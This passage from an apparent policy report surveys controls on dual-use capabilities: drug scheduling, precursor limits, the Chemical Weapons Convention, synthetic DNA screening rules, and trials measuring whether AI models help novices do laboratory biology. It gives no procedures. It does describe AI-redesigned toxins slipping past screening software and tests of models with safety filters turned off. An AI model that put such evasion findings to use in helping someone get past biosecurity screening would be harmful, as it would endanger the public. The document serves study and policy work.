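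Covering inactive substances affects defendants because the 2025 HALT Fentanyl Act applies mandatory minimum sentences to some offences, and a court need not find that the drug has any effect. It also affects medicine, because the family might include a useful painkiller or overdose treatment. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study these substances, with a median federal review of about two months, but scientists told GAO that getting every approval for Schedule I research could take more than a year. The Act eases this by letting scientists with government funding, or with permission to run drug trials, notify the DEA and start within 30 days if they already have a suitable registration. Congress did not include a fast way to remove substances that turn out to be harmless.

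### Limits on cold medicine

Legislators can also control an ingredient instead of the drug. Some cold medicines contain a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine. Anyone could once buy these medicines without a check, but several states restricted sales from 2004. A 2006 federal law put the medicines behind the counter, capped how much a person could buy, and required buyers to show identification and sign a logbook.

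Police reports of domestic methamphetamine laboratories fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, according to DEA data that GAO reviewed in 2013. They rose above 15,000 again by 2010, as small producers adapted. DEA records also show that seizures of the drug along the border with Mexico rose from just over 4,000 pounds in 2007 to more than 16,000 in 2011. Seizures depend on how much officers search as well as how much of the drug crosses, but more searching alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

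Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different dates of the state laws to separate the laws' effect from other trends. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories by 36% but found no change in methamphetamine consumption. Users found another supply, but the limits still had some benefit because fewer home laboratories meant fewer fires and fewer children living with toxic fumes.

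### A treaty that bans by purpose and inspects by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines both kinds of control. Its ban depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless somebody has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A new poison invented as a weapon would therefore be illegal even if it were not on any list.

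Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, and they need to know which sites to visit, so the treaty has three schedules of named chemicals and chemical families. Governments declare who makes or uses these above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, inspects many of those sites. Some plants that make unlisted chemicals must also be declared, but listed chemicals get the closest scrutiny. The routine checks therefore implicitly assume that a would-be poisoner will use a listed chemical, although the ban itself does not depend on this.

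That reliance failed in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, when attackers used a nerve agent from the Novichok family against a former Russian intelligence officer. Soviet chemists had developed the family decades earlier, but it was not on the schedules. The attack was still illegal under the purpose test. In November 2019 the member states agreed on the first additions to the schedules in the treaty's history, which took effect in June 2020.

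*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that drug-discovery software could propose many molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. The result suggests that software can now do part of the inventing that once required a chemist with rare skill, which weakens the schedules. It does not show that the molecules would be as toxic as predicted, that anybody could produce them, or that a beginner could have done the same work, and it does not affect the legal ban.

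In 2025, the OPCW's Director-General opened an address to the organisation's scientific advisers with AI and called it a priority (OPCW, 2025). A working group of 15 experts studied the subject that year, and its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March 2026. The group wrote that the need for extensive tacit knowledge and the difficulty of getting materials and equipment had historically held back the illicit production of chemical weapons. It found that AI tools can lower the technical barriers to planning, and that automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill, though such laboratories are still most common in advanced research. These findings are informed judgements based on expert presentations and published studies, and the group did not measure uplift.

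Many of the report's 16 recommendations are about the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process the declarations that governments send in. Others address misuse. The group wants the OPCW to keep track of companies whose chemistry software anyone can use without an identity check, and to draw up warning signs that national authorities could watch for. It also recommends using AI to look for dangerous chemicals that the schedules miss. That could help get those chemicals listed before an attack instead of after one, but only the member states can change the schedules. The OPCW also has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, as the report acknowledges, so it can do little more with software companies than raise awareness and encourage them to adopt their own checks.

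## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence, the order of the chemical letters in the DNA, into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likens DNA synthesis to printing in its report *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), because synthesis can produce any sequence the user specifies. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. But someone could also order DNA that belongs to a dangerous virus or carries the instructions for a toxin, so many suppliers check orders before filling them.

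Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research or manufacturing firms, and estimate that buyers in the United States make 30–40% of worldwide purchases. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA.) The sellers are more scattered, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 known suppliers in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

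AI can produce a harmful design as text, but a person still needs a company or a machine to make the DNA.

### Two checks on each order

Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group that five companies founded in 2009. Under this protocol, the expert can accept the order, accept it subject to more checks on the customer, or reject it.

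Suppliers also check the customer. IGSC members collect the customer's contact details and institution, compare names with government watch lists, and ask anyone who orders a regulated sequence what it is for. They have agreed to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. If a supplier still has doubts, US guidance advises it to contact the FBI.

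Sequence checks and customer checks would each be of little use alone. Scientists who study a disease or make a vaccine against it have good reason to order sequences of concern, so a match is weak evidence of bad intent. Verifying a customer's name and address doesn't show what the customer is making.

Expert review is the most expensive part of screening. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with an automatic comparison against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. That would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they dropped the idea within months after criticism. Pressure on costs has grown since then because the price of making DNA has kept falling while the cost of an expert's time has not. When the US health department asked for comments in 2020, respondents said screening had become a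 markedly larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA. A supplier that skips the checks can therefore undercut one that does them properly, which helps explain why large companies have asked for regulation.

Two non-profit projects now offer free screening software. One comes from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which began work in 2024. The other, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, so customers can have a confidential design checked without revealing it, and nobody can search the database for dangerous sequences. The 3D-printer laws in New York and California leave the protection of confidential designs to later rules.

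### What the checks take for granted

The sequence check assumes that a dangerous order will resemble something already listed. Congress made the same assumption in 2004, when it outlawed making the smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus partly by genetic similarity, and so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. Manufacturers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious felony, and in 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repeal. AI raises the opposite concern, that screening by similarity will miss dangerous orders.

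Regulators considered a function-based control early on, but in 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would cause disease. The health department's 2010 guidance therefore relied on existing lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. Its 2023 guidance moved partway towards a function-based control by covering sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they come from an unregulated organism.

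Screening also relies on customers having to go to a supplier, which they did for a long time because making DNA took specialist equipment and staff. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, weaken this barrier for reasons that have little to do with AI. Home manufacture of guns weakened the checks made by licensed dealers in much the same way.

The last barrier is the laboratory skill needed to turn DNA into a virus, which some biosecurity specialists have long considered the main obstacle. Researchers have since run trials to test whether AI helps novices with that work. Screening mistakes rarely lead to harm if the skill barrier holds, so much more depends on the supplier catching dangerous orders if it weakens.

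### AI-redesigned proteins

DNA carries the instructions for making proteins. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, examined whether AI protein-design tools could produce versions of harmful proteins that screening software would not recognise. The team worked with four DNA synthesis companies and tested the software that suppliers use. The software missed many of the AI-redesigned variants.

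The researchers then helped develop updates for the software, and companies installed them. Epstein and colleagues report that the updated software missed 3% of the harmful sequences in a second round of tests. Detection improved greatly for the variants that matter most, those most likely to work like the natural protein.

A 97% detection rate is impressive for a system that had been unreliable on the same problem, but it measures how well the software handles a challenge its developers had already seen. Better design tools will present new ones. Suppliers also get the improved detection only if they keep their software updated. Screening has one advantage over drug schedules and the chemical weapons treaty, because companies can update their software without waiting for a legislature or a conference of governments.

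Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote a first technical report in October 2023, almost two years before the paper appeared. In the meantime, the team told screening companies and government officials about the weakness in confidence so that they could repair the software before publication, as security researchers commonly do when they find a flaw in a computer program.

The team did not publish the most sensitive data and code with the paper. IBBIS holds that material and decides which researchers may see it. This makes the results harder to check than if anyone could download the data. The restriction seems reasonable, since the people who most need the details, those who build and test screening software, can apply for access.

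### Do the redesigned proteins work?

The Microsoft-led team's redesigned proteins existed only on computers. A sequence that gets through screening is no threat if the protein it encodes doesn't work, so the study could not show how serious the weakness was.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested in the laboratory whether proteins redesigned by AI still work. The work came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, with partners including Wittmann and Horvitz. Testing redesigned toxins would have been dangerous, so the team used harmless proteins as stand-ins. The AI tools could produce variants whose predicted shapes resembled the original, but the variants did not necessarily keep working. The team concluded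 that current tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and evaded screening. Checking whether a variant worked also took considerable time, skill and money.

Some of the same people took part in both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check. But it makes the first study's discovery look less alarming, and one would not expect the discoverers to be biased in that direction. A larger doubt is whether harmless proteins are good stand-ins for toxins, since some proteins probably tolerate redesign better than others.

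The result is also from 2025, and design tools have improved since then. Even for the tools tested, "not reliably" allows for occasional success. The team offered its test proteins as a general benchmark, so others can repeat the measurement as the tools improve. Repeating it regularly would be more useful than treating the first result as permanent.

AI has weakened the assumption that a dangerous sequence will resemble a known one. For now, though, a person relying on a redesigned protein would still need someone to test in a laboratory whether it works. The natural versions need no such test, and the screening software was built to recognise them.

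### A watermark for designed proteins

Google DeepMind has proposed that design tools watermark their output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated protein sequences and structures without harming the protein's function. A supplier could check orders for the watermark, which would show that a design came from a particular kind of tool.

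Suppliers could use a watermark to identify the tool that produced a sequence, which they can't learn from ordinary screening because it only checks what the sequence resembles. If the tool's developer had its own safeguards, the supplier could be more confident about a new protein that matches nothing in the databases, and a legitimate customer could face less delay.

However, the watermark does not directly show whether a protein is harmful, and its value depends on how many developers adopt it. Suppliers cannot yet learn much about most of their orders from one company's proof of concept. If watermarks became common, they could help suppliers sort orders, but suppliers would still have to rely mainly on the sequence check.

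### Twenty years of voluntary screening

Companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, an American firm founded in 1999, was among the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, partly as a warning. In 2006 *The Guardian* reported that many suppliers checked their orders only sometimes or not at all.

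In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from suppliers that follow them. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to revise as the science changed and would not require the government to create a regulator. The health department issued the guidelines in 2010.

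Voluntary screening worked better than one might expect. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation, found that most suppliers complied. Companies had commercial reasons to screen because a disaster involving synthetic DNA would damage the whole industry, and early adopters also hoped to influence any later regulation. But the report also noted that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers, so requiring them to buy from companies that screen would give suppliers a strong incentive.

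ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, summarises the wider but still voluntary guidance of 2023. The guidance recommended that customers as well as suppliers make sure each recipient of a sequence of concern had a legitimate use for it, and keep records when such material changed hands. It also recommended that makers of benchtop synthesisers verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before the machine produces them.

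President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the guidance a condition of federal funding. The White House published the resulting framework in 2024. Under it, funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they were screening orders and customers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned start dates as April 26, 2025, for the first stage and October 2026 for stricter requirements.

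The framework's verification was weak because suppliers vouched for their own compliance. NIST was to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security was to design stress tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the first stage was due to start, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also called for stronger enforcement and a strategy to cover research without federal funding.

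The replacement was 15 months late. Epstein and colleagues, writing while researchers were still waiting for it, described confusion at universities about which rules applied. Some thought the 2023 guidance was still in effect, while others believed that the framework had replaced it and that no guidance remained once the framework was gone. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in a letter on June 3, 2026.

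### The national policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with a tool that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

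| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients of federal life sciences funding |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own declaration | Certification, with screening tools verified by NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on customers who buy them | Those checks, and the machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
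| Reports to the authorities | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Timing | Due to begin April 2025, then replaced | In stages, with full force in October 2027 |

The biggest change is that NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for deciding what belongs on it, and send test orders to see how well screeners and suppliers perform. In the 2020 consultation, companies complained that without an official list, each interpreted the guidance differently. A common list should make screening more consistent, but an omission would affect every supplier at once, so it is important that NIST can revise the list quickly.

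The requirement for benchtop machines builds a control into the machine, as New York and California want to do for 3D printers. It starts from a stronger position because suppliers have used DNA-screening software for two decades and researchers have measured its performance, whereas nobody has published comparable results for software that recognises gun parts. The buyers are also mostly laboratories that depend on outside funding, not households.

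The government will link compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. An offender can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have good reason not to let individual scientists buy DNA themselves. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects biosafety staff to have a heavy workload, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news story based on coverage in *Science*.

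Esvelt nevertheless welcomed the policy and said it would make misuse harder. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told the same reporters that replacing voluntary screening with verified screening was real progress.

### Buyers without federal money

The main objection is that NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. It encourages suppliers to apply the policy to all orders, but NTI points out that it provides no way to enforce this. Suppliers with both covered and private customers may find it simpler to use one procedure for everyone. Suppliers with only private customers have little financial reason to adopt the policy.

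An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States is done without federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Most privately funded scientists are as harmless as their colleagues at universities, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to be working under a federal grant, so this figure doesn't measure the share of risk that lies outside federally funded research. The policy will reduce the risk of an attack mainly by changing what suppliers do for all their customers, as Esvelt hopes it will. Whether it does should become clear after October 2027, when NIST and others can see how many certified suppliers also screen private orders.

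The other worry is money, because NSTM-6 makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy noted that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. The new policy differs from the 2024 framework largely in NIST's testing, and the framework had already suffered because agencies did not finish their part. If NIST falls behind, suppliers could still be waiting for certification when the rules take full effect, or officials might have to accept weaker proof.

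A later administration can also change the policy without Congress's approval, as happened in 2025. NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years.

Some scientists think screening is largely for show, according to Epstein and colleagues, because universities already supervise the laboratories where people use synthetic DNA. Others think it is useful mainly to the industry, which gains a common standard of care and some protection from liability. A third group wants universal screening because it fears that AI instruction and design tools could let a malicious person cause a pandemic.

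The argument from university supervision is weak because universities supervise only some people, and screening exists partly to catch the others. It is a fair argument, though, against burdening established laboratories with repeated paperwork. The other two groups disagree largely over how much skill an attacker still needs. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that screening was necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

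### The bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the private market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on January 29, 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA or benchtop synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers who want sequences of concern. The Department of Commerce would list these sequences, giving special attention to those that could create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

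The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026. *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup, shows the bill with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills into one law that covers all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test screening tools, including on AI-designed sequences.

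NTI hopes a bill will become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless one of these bills passes within weeks, sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They face less opposition than most proposed regulation because major American manufacturers have endorsed a law for the whole market, which would bind competitors who now save money by not screening.

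Industry support is also a reason for some caution. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and could end up with rules that protect their position. They recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own. Free software should also help, although suppliers still have to pay someone to investigate matches.

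### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

Britain published guidance in October 2024 for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA and for makers of benchtop synthesis machines. It resembles the American guidance of 2023. It is voluntary, and Britain has no purchasing rule like the American one to back it up. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. Suppliers and customers should both keep records of sequences of concern for at least three years.

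The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025, would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders from all customers. It also covers benchtop machines. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. If the Act passes with these terms, private buyers in Europe will face a legal screening requirement that those in the United States do not.

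New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory and leave the details to a regulator. It has stalled, mainly because it would change the country's disputed rules on genetically modified organisms.

National rules can affect suppliers in other countries. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American researchers will need certification, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that US requirements for the whole market could reduce risk in roughly half of global orders. The estimate depends on suppliers using the same procedure for customers elsewhere. There is some precedent, since two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the IGSC and say they screen, although China has no national rule.

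Worldwide screening coverage is hard to measure. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the 700-odd known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and a tally of companies counts a tiny local supplier the same as one that fills a large share of the world's orders. The low figure still suggests that voluntary screening is much less common than the membership of the industry's main consortium implies. Governments in many poorer countries have not taken up the subject.

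*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily. This matters for security as well as science, because researchers who face long delays have less reason to support the system.

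## Laboratory skill as a barrier to biological weapons

Suppliers check DNA orders and customers, but officials don't check whether a customer has the laboratory skill to use the DNA. Many threat assessments nevertheless rely on that skill being rare.

For decades, the evidence that laboratory skill is a barrier to biological weapons came from the history of weapons programmes. Since 2025, researchers have also put beginners in laboratories, with and without AI, and counted how many succeed.

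### Soviet plants that had the instructions

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the need for laboratory skill is a strong barrier to making biological weapons. The paper draws on the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons, which scientists in Russia designed but left to other plants to produce. Staff at those plants received samples and extensive written protocols but could not make the weapons until the designers came to help.

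Getting the anthrax weapon into production at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years. A visiting team worked alongside the local staff to supply what the documents had left out. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, people and surroundings took three more years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

These were professionals with state funding, and a beginner with a chatbot starts with much less. Their experience is good evidence that written instructions are not enough for production on that scale, but it is weaker evidence about small-scale laboratory work, which the recent trials test. The plant eventually succeeded, so the barrier only delayed the Soviet state.

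Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that individuals hold some tacit knowledge, often without realising it, that teams hold some jointly, and that the rest lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A team's shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. Covert programmes are bad at building any of this knowledge because the measures that keep them hidden also stop people learning from each other. A group that produced a pathogen would still need other skills to turn it into a weapon. The American and Soviet programmes both had contamination problems that they sometimes could not solve.

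The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example outside government. In the early 1990s it had money, trained scientists and years with little police interference, but its attempts to spread biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. It also made chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The biological failures are consistent with the argument that skill is a barrier, though the cult also seems to have used unsuitable material, which is a separate problem from poor technique. Its move to chemicals suggests that a barrier in one field can push a determined group into another.

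### A bomb designed from the library

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, the sociologists whose definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge appear earlier, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. They drew partly on interviews with weapons designers, who relied heavily on judgement learned from older colleagues. They suggested that if design work stopped for long enough, this judgement would be lost and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", even if the documents survived.

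The Nth Country Experiment points the other way. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began it in 1964 to see whether a country without nuclear experience could design a bomb. The laboratory gave the job to physicists who had just earned their doctorates, had never worked on weapons and could use only unclassified literature. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

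Nobody built the weapon the physicists designed. They also had some help from laboratory staff, who read their written descriptions of tests and told them what the results would have been. Still, their work counts against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument, because design was supposed to be the part that outsiders could not learn from reading.

A country with a good nuclear bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. Biological weapons require no equally scarce ingredient. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) make this comparison and conclude that the skill to carry out complex procedures is one of the main barriers for novices. If so, a success on paper like the one at Livermore would be more worrying in biology, but only if beginners could also do the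 practical work.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small test of this at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to carry out a harmless experiment with bacteria over about three days. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also gave hints to people who were stuck. The team called the study a pilot and did not claim a statistically significant result.

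The staff's observations may be more useful than the score. In early practice runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The later text version largely avoided this error, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed their work.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were not a random sample of the public.

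In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but staff taught them no laboratory techniques. Participants received goals without instructions, so they had to work out the method and pick the materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

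The five tasks together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but the trial had little statistical power to detect one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes in either group, the researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result rules out a very large effect, but not a moderate one in either direction.

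The other measures mostly favoured AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

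Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. A modest benefit is still the most likely reading of the trial as a whole.

Some of the results complicate both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests some of what people call tacit knowledge is hard to write down but easy enough to film. If so, some of it has been on the internet for years.

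This account also leaves out hobbyists who work six hours a week, thieves, forgers and anyone else who would have to get materials without attracting notice.

Active Site supplied the laboratory and its contents, simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

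### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

Many people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this claim against the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. They worked on a joint team from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think tank.

The DNA assembly task was the only one at which the AI group finished slightly behind. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which can be done entirely at a computer. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people went on to succeed, so poor laboratory technique seemed to explain the failures.

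But many of the 56 had asked for several items, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 20% of all 60.

If everyone who requested materials had started with a workable plan and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right plan were likely to be more careful at the bench too. Practical difficulty also remained, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. In the reanalysis, the advice and laboratory skill both contributed to the failures, whereas the headline result had seemed to attribute them almost entirely to skill.

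The division matters because the two problems change differently over time. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but testing a model's advice doesn't show how well a beginner can follow it.

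Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on novices in a laboratory comes from models that are more than a year out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the reflections of one of the trial's co-authors, who would like to see such trials about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The co-author thinks finding skilled people to run trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

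### Written and computer tasks

AI helps beginners far more with tasks they can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

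The study was less tightly controlled than Active Site's. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience usually did one task under one condition. A few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses could not easily explain a fourfold difference.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that have figures for experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, which weakens the comparison. More strikingly, the AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. A novice can simply hand a written test question to the model, but laboratory work still requires a person to carry out the physical steps.

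*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both trials, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is broadly right, but the reanalysis complicates it. Both trials used models from the same period, and at Active Site those models often failed to help with a purely digital step. Hong and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Experts write test questions with the correct terms and relevant facts, but a beginner may leave out what matters and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong.

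That would also suggest that experts gain more from AI than novices do, and AI developers have found some signs of this. In early 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a test of 33 biologists with doctorates in connection with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those with the internet alone 0.37, a significant difference, though assessors judged none of the plans fully viable.

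The developers ran these tests on their own products, and all of the tests were written exercises. No published trial has measured how AI affects trained biologists' laboratory work. METR's contributor wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define. The lack of such trials is odd, because someone who already has the manual skill needs only the kind of help that AI is best at providing.

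### How quickly can people learn?

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists criticised relying on inexperience as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a protocol reliably or recognise a common failure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

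They accept that the last of these is a real barrier, but say that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including some in high school, enter one international engineering biology competition each year.

Nearly all of those students had teachers, which weakens the comparison with somebody working alone and in secret. Active Site's participants had none, and their results fall between the two positions. Growing cells was easier than sceptics of AI risk would have guessed, but more than nine in ten participants, with or without AI, failed to complete three tasks in eight weeks. Five people completed them using only the internet, in about 156 hours of laboratory time, which suggests that some people could get past the skill barrier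 before AI.

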